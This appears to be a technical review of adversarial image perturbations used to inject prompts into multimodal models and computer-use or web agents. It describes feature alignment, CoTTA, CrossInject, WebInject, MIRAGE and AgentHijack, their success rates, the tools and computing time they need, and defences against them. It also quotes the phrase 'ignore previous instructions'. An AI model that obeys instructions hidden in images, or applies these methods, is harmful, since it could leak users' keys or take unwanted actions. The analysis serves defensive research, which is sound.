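Feature alignment brings an image's embedding close to that of something else, such as another picture or a sentence. It doesn't need readable letters, which the model receives in every attack described so far, even if the user can't see them.

### Moving an embedding towards a target

Let $f$ be the vision encoder, $x$ the original image, $\delta$ the change to its pixels and $t$ the embedding of the target. The attacker looks for

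$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\qquad\text{where}\quad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The condition on $\delta$ means that no colour value may change by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the original image has the embedding (1, 0) and the target has (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the attacker's changes move the image's embedding to (0.8, 0.6), the similarity becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The angle between the image's embedding and the target's shrinks from about 53 degrees to 16, while the picture may look much the same.

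Such a large move is possible because an image contains so many values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. To raise the similarity by 0.36, as in the example, each value has to contribute only about two millionths on average. The attacker finds the useful direction for each value from the gradient, which shows how the similarity responds to a small change in that value. If $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$, the total effect is roughly

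$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i\ \le\ \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

and the attacker reaches the upper limit by moving every value the full budget in its helpful direction. This approximation holds only for small changes, so the software takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient each time.

### What a budget of 16/255 looks like

Most of the experiments below use a budget of 16/255. Each colour value lies between 0 and 255 and may rise or fall by up to 16 levels, or about 6% of the scale, so two identical neighbouring pixels can end up as much as 32 levels apart. As with faint text, the changes are easiest to notice on plain surfaces such as a clear sky, where they can look like grain, blotches or a faint pattern.

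The attacks use much of this allowance. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report the average size of the changes made by their method, O-Attack. Converted to the 255-level scale, the average change was about 9 levels at a budget of 16, and about 6 levels at a budget of 8. Halving the budget also cut the attack's average success on six commercial models from 81% to 48%. (Success here meant that the model described a different picture, not that it followed an instruction.)

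In work by Sharif and others, people noticed changes of 16/255 more than changes limited by their combined size over the whole image, though researchers often call perturbations of 16/255 imperceptible.

### Forcing a fixed reply

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh et al., 2023) was among the first papers to use perturbations for indirect prompt injection. It tested two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Writing the instruction on the image as ordinary text had no effect on either model, so hiding the text would not have helped.

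They then looked for an image whose embedding matched the language model's embedding of a written prompt, but this failed too. The image encoder and the language model's text embeddings were trained separately, and images and texts end up in different regions of the space, a mismatch known as the modality gap. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole image into one vector, the size that its language model uses for a single token. Even if the match had succeeded, the model would have lost the picture's content and couldn't have answered the user's questions about it.

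Bagdasaryan and colleagues succeeded by optimising the model's final output instead of the embeddings. They ran the whole model on the image with a plausible question, compared its reply with a string they had chosen, and adjusted the pixels until the two matched. This can make a model show the user a phishing message, for example.

A fixed reply can also influence the rest of the conversation. In an attack called dialog poisoning, the image makes the model announce in its first reply that it will follow some instruction, such as talking like a pirate. The chat software adds that reply to the history, and the model then follows the instruction in later answers while still describing the picture correctly. The attack is not very stealthy, because the user can read the announcement.

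Bagdasaryan and colleagues present these results as proofs of concept and give no success rates. They had white-box access to the models and set no limit on the size of the perturbation.

### Steering the tone of answers

A fixed reply looks odd if it doesn't fit the user's question. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tries to make models answer any question about an image correctly but with a slant, such as a positive tone, a political bias or an added advertisement.

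For each of 15 images, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them with the desired slant. They used 40% of these pairs to optimise the perturbation, again by comparing the whole model's replies with the desired ones, and kept the rest for testing. The perturbation acts as a soft prompt, a set of vectors that steers a language model without being readable text. The table shows how often the replies had the desired property for a clean image, a clean image with a typed instruction, and the perturbed image without one.

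| Goal (clean / typed / perturbed) | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% / 61% / 44% | 13% / 68% / 41% | 11% / 36% / 43% |
| Answer in Spanish | 0% / 79% / 80% | 0% / 1% / 21% | 0% / 1% / 37% |
| Add an advertisement | 0% / 36% / 51% | 0% / 9% / 33% | 0% / 1% / 49% |
| Add a link | 0% / 11% / 22% | 0% / 9% / 25% | 0% / 1% / 31% |

The perturbation often worked better than a typed instruction, partly because these three models were poor at following instructions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on image descriptions had suppressed abilities that the perturbation restored. A current commercial model would answer in Spanish if someone typed the request, so the perturbation would have much less advantage over typing.

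The main tests used a perturbation budget of 32/255, twice the usual one. Halving it to 16/255 cut the rate of positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for clean images. The attack also didn't transfer usefully to GPT-4o. Images prepared on MiniGPT-4 lowered GPT-4o's share of positive answers from 28% to 23% and barely changed its share of negative ones, from 5% to 6%. The only large increase was in neutral answers, from 67% to 83%.

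### Matching the features of another picture

Both methods run the entire model at every step, so they need the weights of the target model or at least a similar one. Only feature matching is feature alignment in the strict sense. It needs just a vision encoder, and good encoders are freely available.

| Aim | What the software compares | What it has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | The model's reply and one chosen string | The whole model |
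| Slanted answers | Replies to many questions and slanted versions of them | The whole model |
| Matched features | The image's embedding and a target's embedding | One or more encoders |

*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) used a picture as the target instead of text to get around the modality gap. The attack, CrossInject, first rewrites the attacker's instruction as a scene. For example, a request to polish some text becomes a person polishing their words in an empty room. An image generator draws the scene, and CrossInject then changes the user's image until four open encoders give it features similar to those of the drawing.

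A scene like this can suggest a task but can't spell it out. In CrossInject, the attacker also plants the instruction as plain text in a document or web page that the agent reads, and adds an optimised string to the user's typed command. In an ordinary indirect injection, the attacker would have no access to that command.

Wang and colleagues tested two agents, a recipe writer and a poem writer, on two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The attacker tried to make the agents do an unrelated task. An older method that used only a perturbed image never succeeded. For one injected task, classifying the sentiment of a text, the researchers kept the document and the typed string in place and varied only the image. The results below are averaged over the two agents and two models.

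| Change to the image | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Random noise of the same size | 71% |
| Aligned with the instruction's text | 79% |
| Aligned with a generated picture | 90% |

In these tests, typed text delivered the injection, and the attack worked 72% of the time without any change to the image. Aligning the image's features with a target clearly strengthened the attack, and a picture was a better target than text.

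### CoTTA, which adds faint letters

An attacker who wants an exact sentence needs a target that contains it. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture of the words as the target. Of these methods, its attack, CoTTA, comes closest to delivering a complete message to a closed model through an image without help from typed text.

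CoTTA first draws the desired sentence across the middle of the image by shifting the pixel values under the letters by a fixed amount, much as visual styling does. It then adds a perturbation that moves the image's features towards both the text embedding of the sentence and a picture of the sentence in white letters on black. It compares features for the whole image and for individual patches, and adjusts the size and angle of the faint letters as it goes.

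The software also alters the target picture during the attack, bringing its features closer to the sentence's text embedding while keeping them apart from those of the image under attack, so that the target doesn't become too easy to match. The faint letters and the perturbation together must stay within 16/255.

Ding and colleagues optimised the images on three open encoders and tested them on four commercial models. In one task, the model had to describe each of 100 photographs, and the attacker wanted it to recommend an online search instead. In the other, the model had to answer 100 science questions with pictures, and the attacker wanted it to answer "none of the above" every time. The table compares CoTTA with FOA-Attack, an earlier method that matches features and adds no letters. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave FOA-Attack a picture of the sentence as its target.

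| Model | Description: CoTTA | Description: FOA-Attack | Question: CoTTA | Question: FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 42% | 82% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 22% | 58% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 69% | 79% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

M-Attack, another method of the same kind, did about as well as FOA-Attack. Agent-Attack, which aligns the image only with the target text, never exceeded a 7% success rate. In a larger test of the description task with 1,000 photographs, CoTTA succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o, 54% on GPT-5 and 73% on Gemini 2.5.

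These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. A language model scored how similar each reply was to the attacker's sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. On the description task, the average score was only 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for GPT-5, so many of the successes must have been partial matches. On the science questions, the average scores were almost the same as the success rates (0.82 and 82% for GPT-4o), which suggests that the model gave the attacker's answer either in full or not at all. The science result is more convincing, although the attacker's answer, "none of the above", is a short and quite natural reply to a science question.

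Ding and colleagues also used a looser measure for the descriptions, which compared the reply with the model's own description of the black-and-white target picture. A reply that describes certain words on a black background would count as a success under that measure. Such a reply shows that the model misperceived the image, not that it obeyed a command, because a user who asks for a description wants to know about any words in the picture.

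### How much of CoTTA is visual styling

Ding and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time and measured success on GPT-4o's descriptions again.

| Version of CoTTA | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Complete | 74% |
| Without alignment to the target text | 70% |
| Without changes to the target picture | 68% |
| Without the faint letters | 54% |
| Without alignment to the target picture | 22% |

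Alignment with the picture of the sentence mattered most, and the faint letters added 20 points. CoTTA therefore combines feature alignment with visual styling, and its 74% success rate reflects both.

The table has no row for the faint letters alone. Ding and colleagues say only that the letters have limited influence unless someone asks the model whether the image contains text. In Zhu's experiments, faint text at the same budget was enough to make a large open model give the attacker's answer 65% of the time. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the letters may contribute more on some models than they did on GPT-4o.

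Even the version without faint letters may still contain writing, because its target is a picture of words and matching the target's features could produce shapes like letters. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations until they were visible, they found outlines of the objects in the target picture. If the same happens with a text target, some models may be reading very faint writing.

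Cisco has reported a related effect, in which small pixel changes to a degraded picture of text can make some models read it or comply with it again. The changes bring the picture's embedding closer to the embedding of the words it shows.

CoTTA's only evidence that its images are hard to notice is the examples printed in the paper, and it reports no test on viewers. The letters are in the centre of the picture, where people are likely to look, although the perturbation on top of them may help disguise their shape.

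### Why transfer is the hard part

Outsiders can't calculate gradients for the closed models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so an attacker has to rely on surrogates. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), a perturbation transfers if the gradient direction that works on the surrogate also works on the target, but this is difficult because part of that direction usually reflects peculiarities of the surrogate.

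Suppose an attacker can brighten two pixels, A and B. Brightening A raises the surrogate model's score by 3 and the target model's by 2. Brightening B raises the surrogate's score by 2 but lowers the target's by 4. The attacker sees only the surrogate's score, so they brighten both pixels. This raises the surrogate's score by 5 but lowers the target's by 2.

An attacker can catch this mistake by adding a second surrogate. If brightening pixel B raises the first surrogate's score by 2 but lowers the second's by 3, the average effect is −0.5, so the attacker darkens the pixel instead. On the target, this turns a loss of 4 into a gain of about 4. Nearly all recent attacks therefore optimise on several encoders at once.

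*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tests perturbations meant to get agents past price limits. With one surrogate model, the attack worked on GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time. With two, it worked 41% of the time, and adding two more raised the rate by only 4 points. Success also varied by encoder, from 82% on a standard CLIP encoder, the type used for the attack, to 52% on a CLIP variant and 39% to 45% on two encoders from other families. These figures are rounded, and the researchers call them descriptive.

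Other attacks also lose strength on closed models. The two methods in *ADVEDM* (2025), which target models that control robots and similar agents, lost about 20% and 30% of their success when the attacker no longer had partial knowledge of the target. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 open models and reports great difficulty finding any image that would jailbreak models it had not been optimised on. Transfer failed even between models that started from identical weights when one was trained in one stage and the other in two.

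### Recent progress, measured on descriptions

The newest results look surprisingly strong. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends FOA-Attack. Its method, IAU-FOA, uses five surrogates and matches groups of patches between the two pictures, giving less weight to groups with no good counterpart. It also varies the brightness and colour balance during optimisation so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel values.

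A feature-alignment attack was tested in August 2026 on five recent commercial models, with 1,000 image pairs for each. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o gave the model's descriptions of the perturbed image and the target image a similarity score of at least 0.5. MPCAttack is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 60% |
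| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71% | 81% |

Nie and colleagues report an average of 77% for O-Attack on ten commercial models, using only three CLIP encoders as surrogates. They attribute part of the improvement to the choice of layers. Earlier attacks matched only the encoder's final output, but the researchers found that some slightly earlier layers of the surrogate resembled the target models more closely when they compared how different models represent the same 1,000 images. O-Attack therefore aligns several late layers at once. It also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during optimisation, which makes the perturbation less likely to depend on the details of any one model.

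In these experiments, a model mistakes one picture for another, which can let unsafe content go undetected. When Nie and colleagues asked models to check images for such content, O-Attack cut the detection rate from 76% to 9% on GPT-5.5 and from 66% to 1% on Claude Opus 4.8. But no image in these experiments contained an instruction, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often feature alignment delivers one.

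A false scene transfers better than a jailbreak or an exact sentence, probably because encoders trained on similar collections of captioned images represent a market or a kitchen in roughly the same way. How a language model responds to an unusual set of vectors depends on its own training and on its connection to the encoder, which *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks* also identifies as critical for transfer. The Claude results fit this explanation. Claude 4.5 resisted nearly all attempts to make it produce a chosen sentence, while Claude 4.6 described the wrong picture in 82% of O-Attack's tests. However, these are different versions, and O-Attack is a stronger method than those tried on Claude 4.5.

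### Tools and computing time

Feature alignment requires open vision encoders, a machine-learning library such as PyTorch to calculate gradients, and a graphics processor (GPU). CLIP is the usual encoder, often combined with similar models such as SigLIP or with DINOv2, which was trained only on images. Published optimisation methods include projected gradient descent and SSA-CWA, which was designed for several surrogates. CrossInject also requires an image generator such as Stable Diffusion.

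These attacks now need only modest computing power. O-Attack takes about four minutes per image on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. A faster version takes about a minute and a half, but its average success rate is 72% rather than 81%. Optimising through a whole model is slower. The self-interpreting images made this way took between one and three and a half hours each, and those for LLaVA needed two professional GPUs.

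The code for IAU-FOA, O-Attack and the self-interpreting images is public, so an attacker doesn't have to invent or program a method. The attacker still has to get research software running, choose suitable surrogates and test the results on the closed model. This is much harder than typing words into an image editor, but many people with some training in machine learning could do it.

### Compression, resizing and noise

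A perturbation depends on small differences between pixels, and ordinary image processing destroys many of them. Halving an image's width and height by averaging turns each block of four pixels into one. If the attacker changed the four by +16, −16, +16 and −16, the changes cancel out, whereas a change of +16 to all four survives in full. Shrinking therefore removes fine patterns and leaves broad ones. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it discards fine detail first.

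The older attacks were fragile in this respect. JPEG compression reduced the self-interpreting images' rate of positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for clean images. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, worked equally well. Zhang and colleagues write that random noise gave similar results, but in their figures the rate of positive answers rose to 66% with noise, and the rate of negative answers hardly changed. They also tried an attack that confines the changes to a visible patch, which still produced positive answers 52% of the time after JPEG compression.

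Newer attacks hold up better. Jia and colleagues applied six defences and averaged the results over six commercial models.

| Defence | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 86% |
| JPEG compression | 64% | 80% |
| Fewer colour levels | 61% | 78% |
| Smoothing (total variation) | 57% | 74% |
| Median filter | 38% | 61% |
| ComDefend | 39% | 62% |
| DISCO | 38% | 59% |

The median filter, ComDefend and DISCO helped most, but IAU-FOA still succeeded about 60% of the time against them. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and the other two are neural networks that try to restore the clean image. The attackers had not adapted to any of the defences. The test used only 100 image pairs per model, and these seem to have been easier than average, because IAU-FOA's success rate without defences on the same six models was 75% with 1,000 pairs.

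The difference between old and new attacks may arise partly because current methods randomly crop, resize or recolour the image during optimisation. Only changes that still work after this survive, and they tend to be broad shapes. Jia and colleagues did not test resizing as a defence. CrossInject was also hard to disrupt. Blurring the image lowered its success by only about 3 points, though much of that attack was in the typed text, which blurring can't affect.

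All of these defences work on descriptions or slanted answers, and the main experiments on CoTTA include none of them. An exact sentence probably contains more fine detail than a general scene, so it may be easier to destroy. However, strong filtering also blurs the small print that a user may want the model to read.

Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. Longer reasoning is not a substitute for filtering because the model reasons from the encoder's features, which already describe the wrong picture.

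A contrast boost might help text scanners detect the faint letters in CoTTA, but it would also amplify the perturbation covering them, which can be just as strong. Other scanners compare the image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, such as flipped or compressed ones. For an ordinary photograph, the embeddings should stay close together, while a perturbation may lose its effect in the copies. Zhang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.86 for clean images and 0.61 for perturbed ones on MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the two groups overlapped too much for the scanner to distinguish them reliably.

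## How often a perturbed image delivers the intended instruction

The highest success rates for feature alignment on closed models come from tests in which the model described the wrong picture. An attacker who wants a reply to contain a particular web address, or an agent to run a particular command, needs a much more specific result. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured both kinds of result on the same replies and found that drift was nearly 90 times as common as the attacker's content.

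### Drift and delivery in the same replies

Liu and Lao combined two published methods. The first, from *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025), optimises a single image so that a model answers many different questions with a chosen phrase. Such an image doesn't look like a real photograph, so they used the second method, AnyAttack, to turn it into a perturbation with a budget of 16/255 and added that perturbation to ordinary pictures.

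They chose seven phrases, including an invitation to visit a web address, a false claim about an election and a request for the user's card number. They optimised an image for each phrase on three sets of open models, with two, three and four members, and added the resulting perturbations to three photographs and four documents or screenshots. This gave 7 × 3 × 7 = 147 attack images. They then asked every model in the set 15 harmless questions about each attack image and its clean original. The number of pairs of replies was

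$$7 \times 7 \times (2 + 3 + 4) \times 15 = 6{,}615$$

The attacker had white-box access because Liu and Lao prepared the images with the same models that answered the questions.

Drift between the replies to the clean and perturbed images was measured in two ways. A program compared their wording and counted drift if the similarity was below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the answer had changed substantially. In a separate check, the same model looked for the attacker's content in the reply to the perturbed image, ignoring anything that also appeared in the reply to the clean one. A match could be the attacker's phrase more or less word for word, a similar kind of content (such as "account number" instead of "card number"), or only a related fragment (such as "PRESIDENT" when the phrase was about an election).

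| Model | Drift, by wording | Drift, by judge | Any trace of the phrase | Phrase nearly word for word | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 79.2% | 0.91% | 0.09% | 2,205 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 56.2% | 0.95% | 0% | 735 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% | 0% | 1,470 |
| BLIP-2-OPT-2.7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2,205 |
| All | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% | 0.03% | 6,615 |

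The 0.76% is 50 pairs. Two contained the phrase, 17 contained similar content and 31 contained only a related fragment. Drift was 88 times as common as any trace of the phrase when measured by wording, and 62 times as common when measured by the judge. The judge's figure is the better measure of drift, because a reply can fall below 0.85 just by making the same point in different words. Liu and Lao report no comparison with random noise of the same size, so some of the drift may not depend on the attack.

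Both near-exact deliveries came from one model and one screenshot of computer code, when the user asked for all the text in the picture. The reply included the attacker's web address but not the word "visit". No part of the phrase "ignore previous instructions and say yes" appeared in any of its 945 pairs. Even if it had appeared, that would not have shown that a model obeyed it, because the attack was optimised to make models say the phrase.

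### How reliable the judge was

Liu and Lao checked the judge by having Claude Opus 4.7 independently label 110 pairs. The two models' labels for delivery had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper sometimes calls Claude a human labeller, but this check shows only that two language models mostly agreed.

When DeepSeek and Claude disagreed, DeepSeek was the stricter judge. It missed two of the three cases Claude labelled as similar content and two of the six Claude labelled as fragments. The true rate of delivery may therefore be somewhat higher, but even three times as many traces would be only 2.3% of pairs.

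The results support two of the paper's other conclusions less well. One is Liu and Lao's claim that deliveries cluster on documents and screenshots, where a web address or account number would fit in. The two near-exact deliveries did occur on such images, but traces of any kind averaged about seven per picture both for photographs and for documents and screenshots, and one screenshot of a chat had none.

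BLIP-2's 0% result is almost no evidence of robustness. According to the paper's appendix, the model repeated the user's question whether the image was clean or perturbed, and a model whose output doesn't depend on the image can't show drift. The result therefore gives little support to the paper's suggestion that BLIP-2 resists perturbations because it compresses each image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it.

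BLIP-2 also distorts the averages, because it accounts for a third of all pairs. Without it, drift by wording rises to 99.5% and traces of the phrase to 1.1%. Each set of models used to prepare an image included BLIP-2, which never drifted, while the others nearly always did. This is why drift appeared to increase with the number of models, from 50% with two to 66% with three and 75% with four, which is close to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

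### Which earlier claims the result disputes

Liu and Lao present their result as a correction to reported success rates of 60% to 80%, which they say combine drift, where the model's output merely changes, with delivery of the intended instruction. The criticism applies well to tests that measure only whether the model's description changed, but less well to some of the works they cite. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, gave no success rates.

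Liu and Lao quote an 81% jailbreak rate from Rahmatullaev and colleagues, who report up to 93% on some models. These jailbreaks are more than drift, because a model that complies with a harmful request has done what the attacker wanted. VisInject shows that their success rate is a poor guide to prompt injection, not that the jailbreaks failed.

The low delivery rate may also come from how Liu and Lao built their attack. They used AnyAttack to convert the optimised image into a perturbation, and this step may have lost the exact words because AnyAttack was trained to imitate photographs, not sentences. Liu and Lao think this is likely, but they did not check by showing the models the optimised images directly.

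Other attacks have done much better with short phrases. CoTTA, which adds faint letters to its perturbation, got GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to answer "none of the above" in 58% to 82% of tests. VisInject's 0.03% therefore applies to one combination of methods on four small models, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and is not a limit on perturbations in general.

Liu and Lao tested only one image on a closed model, GPT-4o. They uploaded the screenshot that had worked best, and GPT-4o mentioned distortion in the picture, copied the original code correctly and did not give the attacker's address. They kept no transcript of this test.

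### From a screenshot to an executed command

An attacker can deliver an exact string far more often by optimising the pixels directly for one model and one position on the screen. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentHijack* with computer-use agents, which take screenshots and operate the mouse, keyboard and command line. They then checked whether each attempt changed anything on the computer.

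The attacker in this study controls one image on a web page that the agent visits. The image, or patch, measures 700 by 500 pixels, and each colour value may differ from the original picture by up to 32 levels, twice the usual limit. The attacker can't change the user's request or the agent's software but has the target model's weights. Liu and colleagues tested each patch on the same model they had used to optimise it.

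The evaluation covered 15 attacker goals, such as copying a private key, changing a configuration file or deleting a folder. Combining each goal with two kinds of web page and four harmless user tasks gave 120 cases. Each case ran once on each of five models, for 600 runs in total.

| Model | Cases | Command in the model's output | Command accepted as an action | Intended change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
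| Qwen3.5-4B | 120 | 107 | 80 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 120 | 85 | 52 | 17 |
| Aguvis-7B | 120 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 120 | 95 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 600 | 507 (84.5%) | 282 (47.0%) | 122 (20.3%) |

In 84.5% of cases, the model's output contained the attacker's full command. In 47.0% of cases, the agent's parser, which turns the model's text into mouse and keyboard actions, recognised the output as the attacker's action. In 20.3%, a program that inspected the computer afterwards found the intended change, such as a copied key or a missing folder.

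All three rates use the same denominator of 600, so they can be compared directly. If every case that passed a later check had also passed the earlier ones, the last rate would break down as

$$\frac{507}{600} \times \frac{282}{507} \times \frac{122}{282} \approx 0.845 \times 0.556 \times 0.433 \approx 0.203$$

On that assumption, 44% of the attempts that produced the command failed before the command became an action, and 57% of the rest failed before the action took effect. Reporting only the share of accepted actions that took effect would give a success rate of 43% from the same data.

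The overall 20.3% also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 successes. The rate for the other four models together is 11.5%. UI-TARS produced the command every time but never carried it out, so a test that checked only the text would have ranked it as the most vulnerable of the five agents, when it was the safest.

### Where the attempts failed

Some commands never became actions because the model wrote them in the wrong format. Aguvis often produced explanations or incomplete commands that its parser could not use. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting, and the two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions. Even after the parser accepted a command, the agent might type it into the wrong window, perform the steps in the wrong order or omit part of it.

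The parser may not be responsible for the whole drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. Liu and colleagues list the 84.5% rate with their live test results, but elsewhere they say it was measured offline on stored screenshots. In some failed cases, the model had produced the command offline but only clicked somewhere on the live page. A browser can crop, compress or slightly shift an image, which might have stopped the patch from working before the parser was involved.

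The patch was extremely sensitive to position. In a separate test, it produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at the position used in training, but in none of 96 attempts across eight surrounding positions. Varying the size or position of the browser window might therefore be an easy defence, because an attacker couldn't predict where the patch would appear. The study did not test this, and an attacker could respond by optimising the patch for many positions, though that would probably make it weaker.

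The user's tasks made the attack easier because all four required the agent to open a terminal and enter something, which is also how the attacker's commands worked. An agent booking a flight would have had to start using a terminal for no apparent reason. The definition of success was also fairly generous for theft, since copying a private key to another folder on the same computer counted even though nothing was sent to the attacker.

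In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file and then returned to the user's task of installing a program. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would not have noticed the copying. Liu and colleagues suggest restricting terminal commands, file copying and changes to settings, and asking for confirmation before the agent does any of these.

### Changing a whole page or one advertisement

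Two other attacks target web agents, which operate a browser and choose their next click from a screenshot. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) presented one of them in *EnvInjection* and later renamed it WebInject. The attacker, who either owns the page or has broken into the site, adds code to the page's source that slightly changes its colours as the browser displays it. The perturbation can cover nearly the whole visible page, with a budget of 16/255. The attacker also needs the weights of the agent's model.

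The main difficulty is that monitors have different colour profiles, so the pixels in the screenshot are not exactly those the page's code produced. When Wang and colleagues optimised a perturbation on a screenshot and added it directly to the page, as earlier attacks would require, the attack never worked. They therefore trained a neural network to predict how a given monitor would change the colours, and included that prediction in the optimisation.

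One study tested 712 real and synthetic pages on five open models. The usual goal was a click at a randomly chosen point, and an attempt succeeded only if the model's output was exactly the intended action. The average success rate was between 96% and 98% on every model, while pop-ups with written instructions reached at most 35%. The attack also worked when the user reworded the request that the attacker had prepared for. The researchers measured only the model's output, not whether a click was completed and had consequences, and they did not test closed models.

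An attacker with this much control over a page could also mislead an agent by moving a button or adding text, so the main advantage of WebInject is stealth, though only on screen. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that detect attacks on web agents, lists both the page's raw HTML and the screenshot as things WebInject changes. Software that inspects the HTML might therefore find the added code without having to recognise the perturbation.

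*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less control. The website is legitimate, and the attacker is an advertiser or merchant who can change only one advertisement or product picture. This image measures about 300 × 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280 × 720 screenshot. An image generator subtly redraws it, and the attack then perturbs its darkest pixels, where changes are harder to see. This attacker also needs the model's weights.

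The researchers used 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. Their main tests used SeeAct, an agent that describes its next action in words and then matches the description to an element on the page. The first rate below counts descriptions close enough to the attacker's goal, and the second counts cases where the agent also chose the exact action and element.

| Model in SeeAct | Description matched | Exact action and element chosen |
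|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| Phi-4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.1% | 95.6% |

The attack rarely worked on closed models. With images prepared on LLaVA, the agent chose the exact action and element the attacker intended 8.4% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 13.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Plain written instructions in the same area of the page did about as well, at 13.5% on GPT-5.4 and 12.3% on Gemini, depending on the wording. The perturbation would therefore make an attack stealthier but little or no stronger. Dai and colleagues used only one surrogate model, and adding others might raise the success rate, as it has for attacks that change how a model describes an image.

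MIRAGE also works less well when the agent's screen resolution differs from the one the attacker prepared for. Dai and colleagues expect optimising for several resolutions to solve this, though preparing one image already took about an hour on average.

### What viewers noticed

Dai and colleagues, unusually, had people judge the results. Thirty participants each saw ten pairs of screenshots, one with MIRAGE and one with another attack, and chose the one that looked malicious. They chose MIRAGE in 22 of the 300 comparisons according to the paper's table, or eight according to its text. When the other attack was WebInject, they chose it 55 times out of 60.

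This shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than the alternatives, which included pop-ups and written commands, but not that people would miss it. No pair included a clean screenshot, and nobody had to find the attack without being told that one was there. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that the changes can be obvious in a light, simple picture.

The WebInject result is more informative because the attack's budget was 16/255, which Wang and colleagues describe as imperceptible, yet people could tell that something was wrong when they had a less altered page beside it. However, Dai and colleagues had to rebuild the attack because its code was not available, and their version may not look exactly like the original. It was also weaker, with a success rate of 34% on Llama-3.2 compared with the original's 97%, although the tasks and the definition of success differed.

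### Questions to ask of a success rate

Readers can compare reported success rates by checking whether the test included the user's own task, whether the attack met its exact goal, whether the system executed an action, and whether the model was open or closed.

| Result | User's task present | Exact goal met | Action executed | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisInject, 66.4% | yes | no, changed wording was enough | no | open |
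| VisInject, 0.03% | yes | nearly | no | open |
| WebInject, 96–98% | yes | yes | no | open |
| MIRAGE, 70–97% | yes | yes | no | open |
| MIRAGE, 8–13% | yes | yes | no | closed |
| AgentHijack, 20.3% | yes, and it also used a terminal | yes | yes | open |

The success rate depends on what task the agent is doing, as well as whether it has one, because an agent already using a terminal is closer to running the attacker's command than one reading a page aloud. For an agent, the relevant success rate is measured by checking the state of the computer or account after the agent acts.

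Access to the model makes the largest difference within a single study. MIRAGE's success rate fell from at least 70% on open models to 13% or less on closed ones. None of these experiments measured executed actions on a closed model. The 8.4% and 13.2% rates count only the agent's choice of action, and in AgentHijack fewer than half of the accepted actions had the intended effect. Images prepared in this way would probably cause actual harm on closed models even less often than those rates suggest.

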